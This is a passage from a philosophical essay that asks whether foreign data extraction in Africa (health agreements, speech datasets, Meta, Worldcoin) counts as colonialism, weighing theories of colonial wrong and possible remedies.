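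Couldry and Mejias, who defend the literal version of the colonial account, doubt that reforms of privacy law can go far enough. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed limiting the combination of datasets, so that companies could not draw inferences that people never agreed to. Couldry and Mejias point out that this contradicts the purpose of corporate data collection, which is to combine as much data as possible. This is a fair warning about the political obstacles to reform, but it is not an objection to privacy theory, since reforms based on a colonial account would face opposition from the same companies.

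The wider theories are less useful for relations between countries. Viljoen's proposal works best where the people affected can decide through shared institutions. Zambians had no say in choosing the officials who drafted the American health template, and Kenyans have none in choosing the Commission that judges their data-protection law. The CARE principles mainly concern peoples within states, so they give little guidance to a government bargaining with a much richer one. African states could bargain together through the AU or ECOWAS, but most have negotiated with Washington individually on health data.

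## Whether what remains is colonial, and whether it is a distinct harm

Even with full compliance with data-protection law, some complaints would remain, mostly about price, bargaining power and who decides. Zambia may get too little for its ultrasound scans, Dholuo speakers have no say over software trained on their language, and a health ministry may have to accept terms that another government wrote. Whether these arrangements are colonial depends on the relationship that produces them. They could be a distinct harm because of what they do to people, even if nothing about that relationship is colonial.

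### The argument for continuity

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, defend their literal use of the word "colonialism" against several critics. Their case has roughly this structure:

1. Colonialism was at its core the seizure of resources on a vast scale by a few powers that claimed a universal right to them. Its methods varied.
2. Those resources made industrial capitalism possible. Slave plantations, for example, supplied cotton and developed ways of managing labour that industry later used.
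3. Companies now take a new resource, human life in the form of data, on a comparable scale. They treat it as ownerless, as colonists treated land, and say that the world needs their data collection in order to understand and govern itself.
4. A practice with the same function and the same kind of justification belongs to the same history, even if its methods differ.

They conclude that data extraction is a new stage of colonialism and may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism, as the earlier seizures did.

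Historians disagree about how much colonial profits contributed to industrialisation, but the argument requires only that the contribution was substantial. The claim that companies treat data as ownerless fits trackers on African ministry websites well. It fits the speech recordings badly, because the projects paid the speakers and Google's African partners formally own what they collected.

The argument depends mostly on inferring that data extraction is colonialism because the two share a function, and this inference is its weakest part. English landlords who enclosed common land also seized resources that fed capitalism and justified it as improvement, but few people call that colonialism. Couldry and Mejias concede that land grabs matter to the history of capitalism too, but reply that the most obvious historical reference point for land grabs is colonial. That makes the comparison natural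 but doesn't prove that data extraction is colonialism. If a shared function is enough, most large-scale dispossession counts as colonialism. If colonialism also requires something like foreign rule, Couldry and Mejias have to show that the data economy involves it.

One objection to calling these data transfers colonial is that nobody conquered or settled anything. Segura and Waisbord argue that the methods of data collection are not colonial because they lack brutal physical violence, and they prefer the term "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers came to rely less on violence and more on law and science. But colonial law usually worked because soldiers had come first, and WhatsApp entered Nigeria without military force.

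A better reply is that some colonialism began with trade. Ypi notes in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that the English East India Company started as an association of just over a hundred merchants. For a long time it worked with the agreement of Indian authorities, who granted it trading posts and privileges. A practice can therefore be colonial without settlers. However, the company later raised armies, collected taxes and governed. Meta does none of this in Nigeria, where a regulator has fined it and a tribunal has upheld the fine.

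### Whether Africa is special

Couldry and Mejias hold that data colonialism can occur "potentially anywhere", because human life is everywhere, and that it does most damage where it overlaps with the legacy of earlier colonial rule. Ugar adds that the companies doing it come from China and India as well as the West, which blurs the old division between colonisers and colonised. If everyone is a subject of data colonialism, including people in China and the United States, the thesis gives Africans no distinct grievance. Couldry and Mejias accept this, since they want a common basis for resistance across the world. But a Zambian negotiator who wants better terms than an American hospital would get needs a different argument.

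In *Data was never free*, written for the ACTS AI Institute, Pauline Soy argues that colonial rule stripped African economies of the capacity to industrialise on their own terms. When technology platforms arrived in the 2000s and 2010s, regulation was weak or borrowed, and the platforms could export data immediately. On this view, digital sovereignty is a form of corrective justice, meaning repair for the effects of a past wrong. The argument holds even if data collection is not a new colonisation, because it depends only on the old one having left Africans in a poor position to bargain.

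Soy's argument depends on showing that link in particular cases. Ireland and Singapore were both under British rule, but Ireland now supervises Meta for the whole European Union and Singapore has a large data-centre industry, so a colonial past does not determine a country's place in the data economy. Both had advantages that most African countries lacked, such as EU membership or a position on major trade routes. The link is easiest to see in Morocco, where a French protectorate preceded French hosting of government pages. Soy's examples, a Kenyan farmer whose cropping patterns train a foreign model and a Ghanaian patient whose data shapes an unaffordable drug, are illustrations, not documented cases.

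Using the word "colonial" can also do harm. Antonio Casilli, a scholar of digital labour whose work Couldry and Mejias discuss, warns against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He argues that this presents formerly colonised countries as victims unable to act. That description would not fit Kenya's courts or Nigeria's competition regulator.

Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, writing mainly about North America, argued in 2012 that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous peoples, and that people who use the word for any worthy reform can feel they have dealt with colonialism while keeping the land. German colonial troops killed roughly half of the Nama in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908, and a disputed genotyping chip is a very small matter beside that. Couldry and Mejias can answer that they mean the term literally and that they acknowledge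 the differences in violence. But if the claim is literal, they need to explain what decolonisation would return, which is much less clear for data than for land.

The thesis also faces an objection from within decolonial thought, which drew heavily on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. Decolonial thinkers argue above all that Europe presented its own way of knowing as neutral and universal, and used this to dismiss all others. Couldry and Mejias mention this argument but write mainly about the taking of resources. A reader could accept everything they write about extraction and conclude that governments need stronger data laws, without ever questioning who decides what counts as knowledge. The objection is fair, and it matters for Facebook's population maps, where Birhane's complaint was about authority over knowledge of Africans, though it matters little for the price of an iris scan.

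### What philosophers think made colonialism wrong

Murder, forced labour and theft are wrong wherever they happen, so listing colonial atrocities does not explain what was wrong with colonial rule itself. Philosophers therefore ask whether even a peaceful, well-run colony would be wrong. Their answers help with the data cases, which involve no atrocities. According to Moore (2016), some hold that colonialism was unjust only because of what colonisers happened to do, while others find one, two or three injustices in the practice itself.

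For Ypi, the wrong of colonialism is that colonisers created and upheld a political association that denied its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. They imposed the association on others, and usually also gave them less say within it. Ypi draws on Immanuel Kant, who condemned both conquest by force and contracts that took advantage of local people's ignorance. The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, for instance, had Māori chiefs give up sovereignty, while the Māori text had them give up only the government of their land and keep their chieftainship.

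The commercial plan for the Nama samples resembles this, and so does the consent that Worldcoin's agents entered for some Kenyans. The American health agreements come closest. Ypi notes that many colonial treaties were made with people who had come to depend on goods Europeans introduced, such as alcohol and guns. HIV medicine is a far better thing to depend on, but dependence on it gives the supplier the same kind of leverage. Ypi also argues that states which deny others equality to win advantages for their own companies differ from the old East India companies only in degree. The American strategy openly aims to help export American health products.

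However, Ypi's account is about relations between political communities, so it does not cover Meta's dealings with its Nigerian users. Governments did make the health agreements, but Ghana and Zimbabwe walked away from theirs, which a colony could not do.

Ypi's account also offers a reply to the objection that Africans gain useful services. Suppose parents force their daughter into a bad marriage, regret it, and then force her into a better one. She still had no say in the second marriage. Likewise, the value of HIV medicine does not answer a complaint about who wrote the terms. The analogy works less well for WhatsApp, since nobody forces a trader in Kano to install it, although losing touch with customers is a serious drawback of refusing.

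Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), doubts that colonialism involved any such further wrong. Valentini imagines Sweden peacefully taking over Canada and governing it justly, with equal votes for all. Many people feel that something is still wrong, but it is hard to say who the victim is. If Sweden wrongs each Canadian because none of them consented, then every state wrongs the citizens who never consented to it, including anarchists in Sweden. If Sweden wrongs Canada as a collective, then a tyranny would also be wronged by a forced takeover, even one its people welcomed. Valentini concludes that colonialism was abhorrent because of familiar wrongs such as racism, violence and exploitation, rather than a distinctive procedural wrong.

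The same difficulty arises with data. If the Zimbabwean state's consent is what matters, China wronged nobody, because Zimbabwe's government agreed to the face-recognition deal. If each citizen's consent matters, Zimbabwe's government wronged them, as any government might by putting their photographs in a database without asking. It doesn't matter in either case that the company was foreign. And if each of more than four million Dholuo speakers had to agree to a dataset, nobody could make one.

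Van Wietmarschen's *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) defends Ypi's account against this dilemma. Massimo Renzo's *Why Colonialism is Wrong* (2019) also treats the choice between individual and collective as a false one. If an outsider overrides a couple's decision about how to raise their children, the outsider wrongs both parents, even if one privately preferred the outsider's plan, because they have lost the chance to decide together. Citizens have a similar interest in deciding together through their own institutions. On this view, an outsider could wrong Zambians by overriding a decision of their parliament, even though many Zambians disagreed with it.

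*Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz 2015) develops this idea furthest. Stilz describes people as both "takers" of their institutions, who need protection and services from them, and "makers", who want to shape them. From 1919 the League of Nations supervised some colonial powers and required annual reports from them. Even if this oversight had produced decent government, the people governed would still not have been makers. Stilz compares this to a university dean who takes the choice of a new colleague away from a department. Its members could reasonably feel disrespected even if the dean appointed the candidate they wanted. By the same reasoning, Zambians could object to American officials setting Zambia's malaria targets, even if their own ministry would have chosen the same numbers.

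Stilz does not require every individual's consent, only that most people, with their basic rights secure, willingly support their shared institutions. Sweden is therefore not a colonial power just because a few anarchists there reject the state. A relationship can also become acceptable after a bad beginning. American planters overthrew Hawaii's queen in 1893, but more than 90% of voters later approved statehood. Similarly, H3Africa began with American and British money, but African institutions could still make it their own by running it and choosing to keep it. However, Stilz's theory is about governments, and WhatsApp does not tax or police anyone.

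Renzo sets a stricter test than Ypi. He argues that her account cannot distinguish colonialism from annexation, such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. For Renzo, a colony's people remain a separate political community, but outsiders control its decisions, much as a hypnotist might control a person's. The outsiders must also have legal authority to do so. A country that steers another's policy by bribing ministers, blackmailing the president or rigging elections commits a serious wrong, but Renzo would not call it colonial domination. Unlike a colony, the victim can still demand an apology and sign treaties with other countries.

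By this test, almost none of the cases are colonial. The American proposal to withhold HIV treatment from Zambia looks a lot like blackmail, but Zambia kept the right to refuse and reportedly got the data clauses removed. A Kenyan court struck down Kenya's agreement. The nearest match is the American warrant that can reach a clinic's records in a Johannesburg data centre, because it rests on foreign legal authority. But such a warrant can also reach records in Dublin, and it gives the American government some files without control over South Africa's decisions.

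Critics can reply that they mean neocolonialism. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, used this word in the 1960s for the condition of states that have the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders direct their policy. Renzo requires legal authority, which excludes such cases by definition, but Ypi includes them and cites France's relations with its former African colonies. Critics then have to show that outsiders direct policy. The health agreements are the best evidence, since one government drafted a standard text and most others accepted something close to it. Kenya's and Zambia's changes show that the control was incomplete.

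The willingness of African governments does not refute the charge of colonialism either, since Britain ruled much of its empire through kings, sultans and chiefs who kept considerable powers. But a colonial power had the final say over its chiefs, and no foreign power has that authority over Zimbabwe's ministers. Zimbabwe's government sought a Chinese security system, and it shares responsibility for what followed. "Colonial" is the wrong word when an African lender shames African borrowers.

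Agrawal and Buchanan have recently argued that the fundamental wrong of colonialism is the colonisers' assumption that the colonised could not manage their own lives. Daniel Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that this does not fit several plain cases of colonialism, including Japan's rule in Korea and the French invasion of Algeria. It fits the data cases poorly too. WhatsApp offered Americans the same terms as Nigerians, and the clearest doubt about the judgement of poor Kenyans came from the Kenyan judge who thought they might be unable to resist an offer of 25 tokens.

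Weltman also points out that a wrong can be part of a practice's nature without being unique to that practice. Every one-sided data deal may deny people a say, for example, but trade treaties and loans can do so too. "Distinct" here means that the harm does not reduce to a loss of privacy, exploitation or some other known injury. It can still occur outside data and outside Africa.

### What copying takes away

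The most important difference between data and what colonial powers took is that data can be copied. Settlers who took a farm left its owner without land, but a company that copies a speech dataset leaves the original behind, which is why economists call data a non-rival good. This also makes restitution harder to imagine, since a country that is sent a copy may never have lost the data.

However, copying can take away control and bargaining power. H3Africa's committee, for example, cannot retrieve a file after someone has downloaded it. If a health ministry gives an aid donor a copy of its tuberculosis scans and the donor publishes them, the ministry still has every scan, but companies no longer have a reason to offer cheap tests in exchange for them. The early transfer of virus samples to Washington poses the same risk.

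Unlike a dataset, a chip cannot be used to train two companies' models at the same time, so a company with thousands of chips can turn a public dataset into a product while a university waits for a machine. But the university lacked chips before anyone copied the data, so copying did not cause that shortage, though the shortage explains why the company gains more from the copy. Copying would harm African developers only if the company's product drove theirs out of the market.

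A country that gives away a copy of its data loses more bargaining power when similar data is hard to get elsewhere. Dholuo recordings never gave their holders much bargaining power, because a company can make new ones cheaply. Even rare African genetic variants may also occur in people whose ancestors left the continent, as with the cholesterol gene that researchers studied in Texas. A new virus may exist in only one country for its first few weeks, so a country loses the most bargaining power when it shares outbreak samples for free.

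### One deal measured against three baselines

An invented example shows why people disagree about harm. A foreign government wants a copy of a country's health records, which are worth 320 to it. Sharing costs the country nothing directly, because it keeps the originals. The foreign government pays with aid worth 100 and keeps a gain of 220. If the two sides split the value evenly, each would get 160. Suppose that, before the talks, the country was receiving aid worth 120 without having to share any records.

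| Compared with | Worth to the country | Effect of a deal worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal and no aid | 0 | Gains 100 |
| An even split | 160 | Loses 60 |
| The earlier aid | 120 | Loses 20 |

The foreign government will say it owes nobody aid, so the country has gained 100. A critic of extraction will say the country has lost 60. A patient who relied on the old programme may care most about the missing 20.

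PEPFAR's patients have a strong claim to the baseline of earlier aid. The even split is harder to establish. If the foreign government could get equally good records from a neighbouring country for 130, it would not pay more than that. An even split of the 130 it saves would give the country 65, so a payment of 100 would look generous. Estimating how much a country lost therefore requires knowing what the data was worth and what the alternatives cost. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for any of the seven cases.

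If ministers signed the deal in secret, the country's people may have been wronged even though they gained 100, because they had a claim to a say in what happened to their records. They would have the same complaint if the ministers had secretly obtained 160. If parliament had instead debated the deal openly and accepted 100, that complaint would largely disappear, but the deal could still be exploitative. A boatman who demands a drowning man's savings for a rescue leaves him better off than if he had drowned, but still takes unfair advantage of him.

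### Four answers

The table lists four main ways to classify what is left after full legal compliance, with the remedy each implies and the cases that best support it.

| Answer | Remedy | Best supporting cases |
|---|---|---|
| A distinct harm | Payment or a share of income, measured against fair terms | Outbreak samples; perhaps the Lusaka scans |
| A distinct wrong that need not harm | A real say for the people concerned, including the right to refuse and renegotiate | US health agreements; the Nama samples |
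| A sum of known harms | Enforcement of privacy, competition, consumer and contract law | Meta in Nigeria; iris scans in Kenya |
| A useful comparison only | None directly, but closer attention to who writes the terms and who gains | Web hosting; data centres |

The best candidate for a distinct harm is the loss of a people's collective power to bargain over data about them. This loss is separate from any injury to privacy, because even fully anonymous medical scans have bargaining value. It is much harder to distinguish from ordinary exploitation, since a country that sells oil rights too cheaply suffers a similar loss.

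Couldry and Mejias propose remedies that fit this answer, including taxes and sanctions on large technology companies to repair the damage they have done, and the return of data and its products to the people who generated it. They also call for people to boycott extractive technologies and for governments to stop using the companies' products, including free ones. A boycott would hurt a Lagos trader more than it would hurt Meta. Repayment is more promising, but someone would have to decide who receives it, and paying a ministry for scans would not necessarily benefit the women who were scanned.

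**A distinct wrong that need not harm.** On this view, which draws on Ypi and Stilz, outsiders wrong a people when they set the terms for using data about them and the people have no effective way to accept, refuse or change those terms. This explains why a generous health agreement could still be objectionable, and why the Nama could object to a commercial chip that left them no worse off.

This wrong is also harder to undo with data than with an unfair tariff, which a later government can repeal, because a court that voids a data agreement cannot recall the copies of the data.

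The remedy is to change the relationship. Ypi argues that returning territory does not necessarily right a colonial wrong. Some former French colonies have their land back but still depend on France, while the people of Guadeloupe and Martinique are French citizens with full political rights. By analogy, moving servers to Nairobi would do less for Kenyans than a public vote in parliament on who may use their records. This remedy depends on institutions that represent the people affected. A secretive government can claim to represent citizens it never consulted, and most Dholuo speakers have no body that could vote on their behalf.

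One answer is that data colonialism is a sum of known harms rather than a distinct one. Valentini's view of colonialism supports this answer, as do the Meta and Worldcoin cases, where existing law covered most of the complaints. It also lets regulators act without first agreeing on a theory of colonialism.

Adding up the separate injuries leaves out how they worsen one another. A ministry that depends on a donor may accept poor data terms, lose its leverage over the next vaccine, and become more dependent. Each agency sees only its own part. No competition authority oversees governments either, so nobody could fine the United States for abusing its position as Zambia's main source of HIV medicine.

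Data colonialism is useful only as a comparison. Thatcher and his co-authors originally used the term as a metaphor. Comparing data transfers with colonial trade raises good questions about who wrote a contract, where the processing happens and who keeps the profit. The comparison adds little else in the hosting and data-centre cases, because hosts mostly earn fees and the dispute in Cape Town is mainly about water and power. It can also suggest the wrong remedy, because it makes local processing look like a solution even where foreign companies would keep the models.

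Of the four, the distinct wrong has the best support, but only in a few cases. The health agreements are the clearest of these, because they were made between political communities, one side had great power over the other, and the people concerned had little say. "Neocolonial" is a defensible word for those agreements, at least where governments accepted the template with few changes. Elsewhere the colonial past may help explain why African countries bargain from weakness, as Soy argues, but that does not make each data transfer a colonial act. Known harms, taken together, are enough to account for the Meta and Worldcoin cases, apart from the unsettled question of what a fair price would have been. A distinct harm remains possible for outbreak samples, but proving it would require evidence that a country could have got better terms and lost the chance because of the early copy.
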